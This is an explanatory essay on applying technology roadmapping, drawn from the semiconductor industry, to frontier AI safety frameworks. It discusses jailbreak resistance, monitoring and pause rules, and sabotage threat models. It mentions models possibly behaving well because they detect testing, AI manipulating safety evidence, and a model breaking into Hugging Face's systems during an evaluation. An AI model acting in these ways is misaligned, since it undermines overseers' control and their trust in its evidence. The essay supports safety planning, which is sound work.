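# Technology roadmapping for frontier AI: linking capability thresholds to safety research and deployment gates

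## What technology roadmapping is and how it works

Technology roadmapping is a method for planning research. A company or a whole industry decides what its products must be able to do by certain dates, then works backward to the technologies it needs and the research it has to start. The result is a technology roadmap, a chart or report that links needs, products, technologies and research on one time axis, with dated targets. Electronics firms made the method popular as a way to have technologies ready when customers wanted them.

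The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, seem to face a similar timing problem. Their models keep gaining abilities, some of which could cause severe harm, and the safety measures against them take time to build and test. A safety measure is anything that lowers the risk from a model, from filters that block misuse to protection of the model's files against theft. Roadmapping was built to have technologies ready when customers want them. Whether it can also have safety measures ready before dangerous capabilities arrive depends largely on how much it relies on there being a customer, which is easiest to see by examining the method's parts.

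### From car radios to semiconductors

Histories of technology roadmapping usually begin at Motorola in the 1970s. The American electronics company was investing heavily in fast-changing technologies, and its managers wanted that spending to line up with the products they hoped to sell. Charles Willyard and Cheryl McClees described the practice in a 1987 paper. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, count it as the first journal paper on the subject. Phaal (2015), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, reprints Motorola's first published chart, which links investment in car radio technology to the company's product plans over ten years.

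Motorola kept two kinds of roadmap. An emerging technology roadmap covered a single technology, with a forecast of its progress and a comparison of Motorola's abilities with those of its competitors. A product technology roadmap covered a whole product line in eight parts, including a description of the market, a technology forecast, the allocation of engineers and money, and a matrix of planned products and their functions over time. The eighth part was a minority report on promising ideas that had neither consensus nor a persuasive advocate, so that senior managers would at least see them.

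Kerr and Phaal found earlier examples in the archives. NASA engineers drew up what they called a coarse roadmap of space missions in 1963. In 1967 Boeing charted how scientific instruments might develop from a Mars mission planned for 1973 to the missions that would follow in 1975, 1977 and 1979. Both were planning for missions rather than consumer markets, and the motions of the planets determined Boeing's dates. This is a small piece of evidence that roadmapping can work with deadlines that customers don't set.

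Roadmapping became well known through the semiconductor industry. In the early 1990s, American chipmakers feared that Japanese competition might cost them their lead and perhaps put them out of business. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, had the idea of an industry-wide technology roadmap, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body, organised one. Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, reconstructed the process from interviews with four of the people involved. A steering committee of 20 senior executives from industry and government set the scope, and the heads of the working groups wrote draft roadmaps for participants to criticise. The drafts then went to a three-day workshop near Dallas in November 1992, where 178 people worked from seven in the morning until ten at night or later. In each working group, anyone who made a comment that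 did not start from a need had to put money in a bowl.

The first US semiconductor roadmap covered fifteen years, although a typical product in the industry lasted only three. Revised US editions followed in 1994 and 1997, and from 1999 to 2015 trade associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly produced an international roadmap. Phaal credits the effort with speeding up innovation across the sector.

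### The layers of the chart

Roadmaps vary in appearance, but the standard form is a stack of horizontal bands above a time axis. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997) gives the example of a car that uses much less fuel. The top band of its roadmap would show the market, where drivers want cheaper motoring and another oil shock would increase that demand. The next band would show the product, a car that does 60 miles to the gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. The technology band would list what the car needs, such as lighter materials and faster engine controls, and the date each must be ready. The bottom band would show the research projects that must finish before those technologies can exist.

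Most of the chart's value is in the lines between its bands. A manager can follow a line up from a research project to the sale that is supposed to justify it. The lines also make it easy to spot a project that doesn't lead to a product or sale, or a product that depends on a technology nobody is working on. From top to bottom, the bands show why, what and how, and the axis shows when.

The usual three layers of a roadmap, which are markets, products and technologies, go back to a 1997 paper by Pieter Groenveld of Philips, though Kerr and Phaal found much the same structure in a 1976 Lockheed study of remotely piloted aircraft. Also in 1997, a working group of the European Industrial Research Management Association (EIRMA) added layers for scientific know-how and for resources such as money and people. The group regarded time as the main parameter of any roadmap, so a chart of needs and technologies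 without dates may be useful but is not a roadmap.

EIRMA's group also distinguished backward planning, which starts with a target and looks for a way to reach it, from forward planning, which starts with a technology and looks for targets it might make possible. The group advised newcomers to start with backward planning, partly because people outside the research department find it hard to care about forward-planning discussions. Its examples of targets included a product, a business goal and compliance with a law. AI safety planning would nearly always be backward planning, with preventing a harm as the target.

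A roadmap is also much looser than a project plan. It gives the targets, the candidate technologies and the dates by which each must perform, and leaves the projects themselves to ordinary project management. Garcia and Bray complain that people call all of this roadmapping, and that the confusion hides what the method adds.

### Market pull and technology push

The two directions of planning correspond to two ideas about where new technology comes from. In market pull, developers build what customers want and will pay for. In technology push, they build what has become possible and look for uses afterwards.

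Garcia and Bray favor pull, in which roadmapping starts from a need rather than a technology. If the need is a car with better mileage, lightweight composites are one possible answer and perhaps not the best one. In their view, a team that starts with the composites and then looks for a need is doing something fundamentally different from roadmapping. They leave Motorola's emerging technology roadmaps out of their guide for the same reason. Their glossary makes the distinction less clear, because its "product needs" include things that technologists believe they can make and that customers have not yet thought of. Groenveld wanted planners to consider pull and push together.

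Researchers have long disagreed about whether market pull or technology push drives innovation, and the evidence does not favour pull as clearly as the popularity of roadmapping might suggest. Chidamber and Kon (1993) reviewed eight of the main studies in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*. In one study, 45 percent of successful innovations originated chiefly in market factors, and only 21 percent in the recognition of a technical opportunity. But studies of this kind start with successful products, which almost by definition met some need of their users, so they may overstate the role of pull. High-fructose corn syrup, a very profitable industrial sweetener, is an example of push because it came out of medically oriented research on cell metabolism. Chidamber and Kon concluded that the answers depended heavily on how each team had framed its question. Studies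 of single firms and projects tended to find pull, while studies of whole economies gave mixed results.

Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, used far more data, covering trade links and patent citations among 307 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012. Hötte found that innovation in supplier industries drove growth and further innovation in the industries that bought from them (technology push), but found no support for demand pull.

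Roadmapping is a way of planning, so a firm can use it to plan from its needs even if most inventions do not start from a need. But this kind of planning requires someone who can state a need, set a date for meeting it and pay for the work. Dangerous AI capabilities fit it poorly because nobody asks for them.

### Seven steps from a need to a report

Marie Garcia and Olin Bray of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, drew on the semiconductor experience to write a procedure that other organisations could follow. Before anyone fills in the chart, they want the roadmap to have a clear scope and a sponsor from the group that will have to carry out the plan. Developing the roadmap then takes seven steps, and they use the semiconductor roadmap as an example for each one.

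The first step is to agree on the product, which can be difficult. Chips go into memories, consumer goods, portable computers and large machines, each with its own requirements, and the participating companies competed with one another on chip designs. They had manufacturing technology in common, so they made that the subject of the roadmap.

When needs are uncertain, Garcia and Bray recommend writing several scenarios and looking for needs common to all of them. If a need is critical in only one scenario, but that scenario is too probable to ignore, research on it serves as a kind of insurance, which planners can increase or cut back as they learn more. Garcia and Bray add that extreme scenarios should not drive the roadmap. That advice is sound for a carmaker but would be strange for severe AI risks, where the extreme case is the reason to plan.

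The second step turns the need into critical system requirements, the essential characteristics of the product, with a target and a date for each. For chips these included lower cost, limits on power in portable equipment and a smaller feature size, which is the width of the finest details that a factory can make on silicon. The planners projected a fall in feature size from 0.5 microns in 1992 to 0.1 microns in 2007, in steps of three years. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.) Fifteen years hold five such steps, so an even rate of progress means that each generation has features about 72 percent as wide as the last:

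0.5 × 0.725⁵ ≈ 0.1

A component's area is proportional to the square of its width, so each step lets a factory fit nearly twice as many components on the same piece of silicon. The target sets a size and a year but not the method for reaching it.

Third, the planners name the technology areas that could help to meet the requirements. The semiconductor group settled on eleven:

- chip design and test
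- lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon
- materials and bulk processes
- manufacturing systems
- computer-aided design of processes, devices and structures
- equipment modelling and design
- process integration
- interconnect, the wiring on the chip
- environmental safety and health
- manufacturing facilities
- packaging

Each area got its own working group and roadmap. Garcia learned from the interviews that environmental safety and health was a late addition. The steering committee did not favour it at first, but a smaller coordinating committee thought it important, and in the end the consensus was that adding it had been right.

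Most of the intellectual work comes in the fourth step, where each group converts the system requirements into technology drivers for its own area. A driver is a variable that determines which technologies are good enough, and its target is the value it must reach by a given date. In lithography, the drivers related to feature size included resolution (how fine a line the equipment can print) and overlay (how exactly one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it). For the fuel-efficient car to reach 80 miles per gallon by 2005, an engine controller may have to handle x variables and adjust the engine every y milliseconds, which requires a processor with a cycle time of z. Without this conversion, the research teams would have a goal but no specification to test their components against.

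Once the targets are set, the group's fifth step is to list the technologies that might meet them and estimate how each will mature. In 1992, the alternatives for exposure, the part of lithography that casts the pattern onto the chip, included x-rays, electron beams and ion projection, and the roadmap gave the projected performance of each at several dates. If the group pursues several technologies in parallel, the plan also needs decision points at which it will pick a winner or drop a candidate. The longer a technology takes to develop, the earlier these decisions have to be made. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* describes an earlier round of US planning workshops in which lithography specialists saw that new exposure tools took so long to develop that the industry had to make its planning decisions quickly to meet its 1993 goal of 0.35 microns.

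The sixth step is to choose among the alternatives. One may be cheaper, another faster to develop, and a third may beat the target by 20 percent. Speed is worth paying for only if the technology lies on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole product can be ready. Garcia and Bray warn that one technology may meet the first target or two and then stall, while a rival misses the early targets and meets the later ones. A planner who looks only at the next date will underfund the rival. Someone planning safety measures for a series of increasingly capable models could make the same mistake by perfecting a safeguard that works on the present model but has no prospect of working on its successors. When uncertainty is high, the remedy is to fund more than one alternative at once.

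The seventh step is to write the report, which contains the roadmap itself, the current status of each technology area, recommendations, the "show-stoppers" (factors that will make the plan fail if nobody deals with them) and a list of what the roadmap leaves out. A much larger group then criticises the draft, asking whether the recommended technologies would meet the targets if they worked, and whether the small group that wrote it missed any technologies. The next steps are an implementation plan and regular revision.

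Sematech, a research consortium of chipmakers and the US government, checked whether and where each proposed project fit on the chip industry's finished roadmap. By 1997 the roadmap had been revised twice and differed noticeably from the first version. Industry roadmaps typically look at least 10 to 15 years ahead, with intermediate points every three to five years, but Garcia and Bray would prefer the time between revisions to depend on how fast the technology changes. For frontier AI, that would mean revising the roadmap at intervals of months.

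### Red cells

The international roadmap listed its requirements in tables, with one row for each characteristic and one column for each year or group of years. The extract below comes from the 2001 edition of ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, to which 839 experts contributed. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches it on and off. All sizes are in nanometres (100 nanometres is 0.1 microns).

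| Year of production | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch, memory chips | 130 | 100 | 80 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Physical gate length, processors | 65 | 45 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

The planners of 1992 had put 0.1 microns in 2007. Nine years later their successors expected it in 2003.

Some of these figures were more solid than others, which the numbers alone did not show, so the contributors colour-coded the entries. White meant that manufacturers knew a solution and were already optimising it. Yellow meant that they knew a solution fit for manufacture. Red meant that nobody knew a solution in which the industry had reasonable confidence. A red cell therefore gave a value required in a certain year, although the contributors did not know how anyone would achieve it.

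Red covered two situations. In some cells, the experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, though no current proposal convinced them. In others, they agreed that it never would, either because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress on that line would end. Readers cannot tell from the colour alone which applies, and the difference matters for planning because research funding may turn the first kind of red into yellow, while the second kind calls for a change of plan.

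The ITRS contributors worried that readers were ignoring the colours. They wrote that some tended to treat any number in the tables as "on the road to sure implementation", which would be "a serious mistake". The 1999 edition had warned of a "red brick wall", a cluster of red cells that could block further shrinking by 2005. The experts who compiled the 2001 edition found that the industry could hit the wall as early as 2003, because the rest of the technology had moved faster than expected. Kahng's *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks* looked at four parameters, including overlay, and put the wall four to six years away, where in 1999 it had seemed to be six to nine. Much of that difference is the two years that had passed, but this is itself a problem, because the deadline for a red cell gets closer every year that the cell stays red.

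Each number was also part prediction and part demand, in proportions that an outsider could not work out. Kahng describes the numbers as messages from the chip industry to its suppliers, with some overshoot built in. If the industry needed a capability in a certain year, it might ask for it a year sooner to be safe. The contributors were also competitors, which limited how accurate they could be with one another. The ITRS committee set the headline targets itself, partly to offset the working groups, which tended to grow conservative about their own requirements.

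The working groups could tie a row in their own tables to a row in the headline table. If the committee then made the headline date a year earlier, every row tied to it moved a year earlier by default, and the group had to reconsider it from there. Production dates marked when the first companies reached production, not when the average factory did. In an AI roadmap, if a dangerous capability is forecast to arrive a year early, the dates of the related safety measures should also move a year earlier by default and then be reconsidered. The capability's date should be when the first developer is expected to reach it.

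### The market premise

The ITRS contributors openly stated the economic assumptions on which the roadmap rested. From 1992 on, these were that continued shrinking would cut the cost per function (such as one bit of memory) by about 25 percent a year and that the market for integrated circuits would grow by about 17 percent a year. The contributors then asked which technical capabilities the industry had to develop to stay on those trends.

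At these two rates, over the roadmap's fifteen-year horizon, cost per function falls to about one seventy-fifth of its starting level and the market grows to more than ten times its size. A supplier who invested in a red cell could therefore expect to sell to a much larger industry if the work succeeded. The roadmap's dates influenced suppliers as long as funding and market growth supported them. Kahng describes an implicit promise of research investment and market growth behind the requirements, and notes that suppliers sometimes ignored requirements that were too difficult and expensive to meet, or delivered late because the market had not grown enough.

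When a cell in the semiconductor roadmap stayed red, nobody could make the smaller transistor, so nobody sold it. But an AI model runs perfectly well when a safety measure is missing, so people have to decide to hold it back.

### The terms on the AI side

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a specified severe harm becomes plausible and stronger safety measures become necessary. One example is the ability to give a person with ordinary scientific training serious help toward a biological weapon. On a roadmap for frontier AI, the threshold would go in the top band, where a chipmaker puts the customer's need. The comparison is imperfect because chipmakers wanted features of 0.1 microns, chose a year for them and could measure the result. An AI developer is trying to build general ability, and dangerous abilities come with it on a date the developer can only estimate.

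A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, which sets capability thresholds and the safety measures tied to them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The basic rule in such a policy is that once a model reaches a given capability, specified protections must be in place. This corresponds to the first two of Garcia and Bray's seven steps, the need and the critical system requirement. A roadmap would also have to supply dates, competing techniques and a research plan, which a conditional rule can omit.

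A deployment gate is a decision point that a model may not pass until the people responsible have accepted stated evidence of its safety. Product roadmaps also have decision points, but teams usually use them to choose which technology will go into the product. A deployment gate must be able to stop the product. People have to make that decision, whereas physical limits stopped the chipmakers whenever a cell in their roadmap stayed red.

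In internal deployment, a company uses a model it built for its own work, such as coding or research, often before any public release. This affects where a roadmap should place its dates. The ITRS contributors dated a technology from when two companies were each making 10,000 parts a month, which makes sense when the purpose is to supply a market. But an AI model that only its builders use can already be stolen, be misused by an insider, or act in ways nobody intended. A gate at public launch comes too late to prevent these harms, so the safety measures have to be ready on the first day of internal use.

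## Which safety measures each capability threshold requires

Garcia and Bray wrote their seven steps for products, but the steps also work for AI hazards. The first entry becomes a harm that the AI developer has to prevent, instead of what a chipmaker's customers need, and the entries below it change to match.

| Step | Semiconductor roadmap | Frontier AI roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the need | Smaller, cheaper chips | A hazard: a severe harm that becomes plausible at a capability threshold |
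| 2. Set the critical requirement | Feature size of 0.1 microns by 2007 | A safety claim: from the first day of internal use, the model will not make that harm significantly more likely |
| 3. Name the technology areas | Lithography, interconnect, packaging and eight others | Misuse safeguards, security of the model's weights, alignment, monitoring |
| 4. Derive the drivers | Resolution, overlay | Measurable properties of a safety measure, such as the effort it takes to get past a filter |
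| 5. List the alternatives | X-rays, electron beams, ion projection | Competing research approaches, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers or vetting its users |
| 6. Choose among them | Cost, speed, performance at later dates | The same tests, applied to later and more capable models |
| 7. Write the report | Status, show-stoppers, omissions | The same, without details that would help an attacker |

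Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

The translation is weakest between the second step and the fourth. In chip planning, the requirement and its drivers were all lengths, so an engineer could calculate whether a given resolution and overlay would produce the required feature. But a safety claim states that something will not happen, and nobody has a formula for converting a filter's test score into the probability of an attack.

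OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains a typical score. The company tested its Astra model with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests for forbidden help with hacking, against 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. What that improvement is worth depends on how often an attacker can try. If ten attempts each had the same independent chance of failing, the probability that at least one got through would be

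1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

for Astra, and more than 0.99 for Sol. Real attackers learn from their failures, which makes this estimate too kind, and OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals, which makes it too harsh. A better driver would be the amount of work a determined attacker needs to get past all the layers together.

Drivers can also be measured in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This requirement is a full driver because it has a quantity, a target value and an obvious way to test it.

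### If-then commitments

AI developers' safety plans came from a simpler device than roadmapping, the if-then commitment. In the general form described in Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, worked this way. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level of capability.

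People who disagree about the future can still agree on an if-then rule, which is part of its appeal. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be much help with a weapon can accept the rule because they expect never to have to act on it. The weakness for planners is that the rule has no date, so a company can follow it, start its research too late, and then have to stop development or deployment to keep following it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has the company start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold.

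The promises were also always a little less firm than they looked. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic but writing for himself, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. It rewrote the policy along those lines in February 2026.

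### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, splits the "then" in two. One column contains what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which it declines to promise on its own. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In condensed form, the table reads:

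| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-novel chemical and biological weapons.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve existing protections: filters, controls on users with exemptions, constant testing, security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
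| **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats | The same argument, but covering well-funded and well-staffed attackers; security at roughly RAND SL4 |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring practices and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
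| **Automated research and development.** AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development, with AI helping to review them; alignment tests; internal testers who outdo the public; risk reports with outside review | Strong arguments that neither users with a leading state's backing nor employees with full access could use the model to cause catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

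RAND SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's leading state hacking groups.

The gap between the two columns varies, and Anthropic is fairly open about this. For non-novel weapons and for misalignment, the company expects to meet its own recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such statement about novel weapons. For automated research, it expects to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk, which it could do and still fall well short of the recommendation.

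The columns also contain different kinds of entries. Most entries in the company's plan are activities, such as logging, testing and publishing, which a manager can budget and schedule, while the recommendations are claims about the world. Only the claims correspond to the critical requirements in Garcia and Bray's second step, so a company could complete its whole plan without knowing whether it had met those requirements.

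### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's maps

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. The High threshold for biology nearly matches Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, since both concern help that lets novices make known weapons.

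At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls in all three subjects. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model. For cybersecurity, it further requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. An internal advisory group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The framework lists many possible safeguards, and OpenAI calls the list illustrative.

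All three Critical entries are red cells with the same rule attached. OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company announced that it would extend the framework.

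Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity was the first category in which OpenAI declared a model Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations separately, among capabilities that needed investigation but did not yet have a threshold. Misalignment has its own row in Anthropic's table, whereas OpenAI treats it mainly as a second way for each harm to happen, alongside malicious users. OpenAI's approach helps with planning because planners must consider what would happen if the model used each dangerous capability unprompted. Anthropic's approach makes it harder to overlook sabotage that isn't tied to a particular subject, such as a model interfering with its successor's training.

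The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They include one for harmful manipulation, which the other two companies' maps lack. For each threshold in misuse and AI research, the framework recommends a security level based on RAND's scale, from the second level for weapons and cyberattacks up to the fourth for full automation of AI research. Of the three companies' requirements, these are the most like a row in the semiconductor tables, because each entry is a number on a common scale and doesn't prescribe how to reach it. For protections other than security, Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

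### One row in full

Non-novel weapons are the threshold with the most mature measures, so that row comes closest to a complete roadmap entry.

The hazard is that someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and deploy a known weapon. Anthropic claims protection only against individuals and relatively small teams who try this by using its products or stealing the model's weights. The claim excludes states and large, well-funded groups. It also excludes some employees, because in May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security must stop at this level. It reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded answers, which a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any question) is more likely to cause than a theft.

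By this reasoning, the most important driver is resistance to universal jailbreaks. Others are the time it takes to notice and close a new jailbreak, how reliably users with exemptions are vetted, and the kinds of thieves the security can stop. A complete entry would also limit how often the filters block legitimate biology, since scientists who are blocked often will press for exemptions.

Anthropic sets a target value for only one of these. The filters must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. This target rules out less robust filters, but it doesn't specify how robust the filters must be to support the claim.

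The existing measures largely follow a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in the public log of its policy. The plan has four layers:

- controls on who gets access and on what terms
- filters that work while the model is answering
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and closing them quickly

Layered safeguards help against repeated attempts because an attacker has to get past several layers and may be noticed at each. The same plan has a longer list of security controls, including ones to limit who can reach the weights, keep out tampered software and detect intruders.

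Much of the remaining research concerns testing. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses, but the hundreds of people who take part may be less skilled than a future attacker. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined, though it had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

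This improves the measurement of the most important driver more than it improves the filters themselves, although a team has to find a jailbreak before it can fix it. Two harder problems remain. The first is to express robustness as an absolute quantity, so that a planner could say how much is enough. The second is to make robustness last. Anthropic concedes that it cannot give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

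### Colouring the rows

None of the three companies marks its entries by how certain the solution is. In the ITRS colours (white for a solution in use, yellow for a known one, red for none that inspires confidence), Anthropic's table would look roughly like this:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | White | Yellow |
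| Novel weapons | Yellow | Red |
| Misaligned AI | White | Yellow for current models, red for much more capable ones |
| Automated research | Yellow, but red for security | Red |

For non-novel weapons, the company's plan is white because the measures are running and Anthropic is improving them. The recommendation is yellow because it also calls for every frontier developer to make a strong case that attackers cannot get round the measures for long. A white rating is less secure here than it was for chips, because a filter that works now may fail within months if somebody finds a new trick, whereas a factory that could print 100-nanometre lines could still print them months later. A white cell therefore needs regular retesting even if the model has not changed.

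For novel weapons, Anthropic's own cell is yellow because it plans to apply known methods to more kinds of use. The recommendation's cell is red, mainly because of misuse. When Anthropic set its testing goal in February, it wrote that it might one day need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. It is hard to be reasonably confident in a defence that hasn't been tested realistically. The automated system that Anthropic finished in October reduces the problem, but it was measured against a bug bounty, and a well-staffed weapons programme might do better than the bounty's participants. Security is arguably closer to yellow, because RAND has published the controls it thinks each level needs, and the difficulty is largely the time needed to build them.

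Anthropic's plan for misaligned AI is white because it consists of reporting, which the company already does. The recommendation is harder to colour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case in eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the latter claim. Anthropic thinks two of them make such misalignment unlikely and the other two make it only somewhat unlikely. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent, but to much less if they share a flaw, for example if models behave well because they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with the chance that capabilities or tendencies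 change suddenly as models grow.

Yellow seems fair because there is an argument that works for current models. But that argument depends partly on what the models cannot do, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that such arguments suit the early stage, when the risk is only plausible. On a chart with a time axis, the cell would turn red when covert abilities become strong, unless researchers have found better evidence about a model's goals by then.

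The company plan for automated research is the most mixed. Anthropic has finished the internal testing system, and the alignment tests and outside reviews use known methods. The security projects are red because Anthropic describes them as a search for possibly unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of protection. The recommendation is red for security and for other reasons. A developer would have to show that even its chief executive could not get round the rules on using the model, and that the model either has no dangerous goals or is unlikely to cause a catastrophe for some other reason. By then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and Anthropic warns that they might have manipulated the evidence. No method for getting trustworthy evidence under those conditions meets the level of confidence that yellow requires.

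This red cell may already be in the current column, whereas those that worried the chip industry in 2001 were still a few years away. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

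Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Both the pause and the proposal make most sense if the safety measures for full recursive self-improvement are not ready.

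A red cell on the chip roadmap could mean that a solution would come late or that it would never come. Controls on insiders will probably come, but late, since banks and nuclear forces have long required two people to approve a dangerous action. Evidence about an AI model's goals may come late or never. If nobody can ever get it, developers need a way to do without it, perhaps by never giving a model enough access for its goals to matter.

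### How far ahead a map can specify measures

Anthropic used to group its measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with specific controls. It now uses the term only for protections it already has. It found a list of controls for future levels "overly rigid", and prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers the argument should cover.

The 2026 change was less abrupt than it sounds, because Anthropic largely gave up a list of safety measures it had not yet written. In October 2024 it rewrote its ASL-3 requirements around outcomes instead of particular techniques. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme to need ASL-4 protections, but left their details to a future update.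 For automated research, it already asked for an argument about misaligned goals alongside the security standard.

There are good reasons not to write a list of required measures. Techniques go out of date quickly, and a company that has promised a particular filter may keep it after a better one exists. A list also invites people to tick off items without asking whether they work together, whereas a safety argument has to cover every route to the harm, including routes nobody had thought of when the policy was written. OpenAI has moved towards such arguments too. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For now, the company regards turning this documentation into a full safety case as an aspiration.

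But planners cannot order equipment, hire specialists or start a two-year project based only on an instruction to make a strong argument. Outsiders also lose an early warning. If a company has published a list of twelve controls and has built only four of them a year before the threshold, anyone can see that it is behind, but outsiders cannot track its progress towards an argument it has not written. The people who eventually write the argument will also have a finished model waiting, and so a strong incentive to find the available evidence sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer to have third parties judge the arguments, which would help with bias but would not tell developers which controls to build.

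Both approaches skip the fourth of Garcia and Bray's steps. The 1992 planners set target values for resolution and overlay and left the method open, rather than listing machines for printing 0.1-micron features or requesting a strong argument that the industry would manage it. AI developers could do the same, and Anthropic's policy already has a few such targets, including security at roughly RAND SL4 and internal testers who outperform the bug bounty. These targets remain valid when techniques change, and research teams can still work towards them.

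OpenAI left the cell for Critical-level safeguards empty for more than a year, then worked them out in a matter of weeks while delaying parts of Astra's development. In July 2026 another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached that level and that the new safeguards were sufficient for release.

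The incident taught OpenAI some details that it could not have written down in April 2025, as defenders of late specification can point out. But the main gap was in coverage. The framework required protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal deployment and did not mention evaluations, and OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every run in which models used tools. OpenAI could have set targets for the share of such runs it monitored and for the time between an alarm and a pause without knowing anything about Astra.

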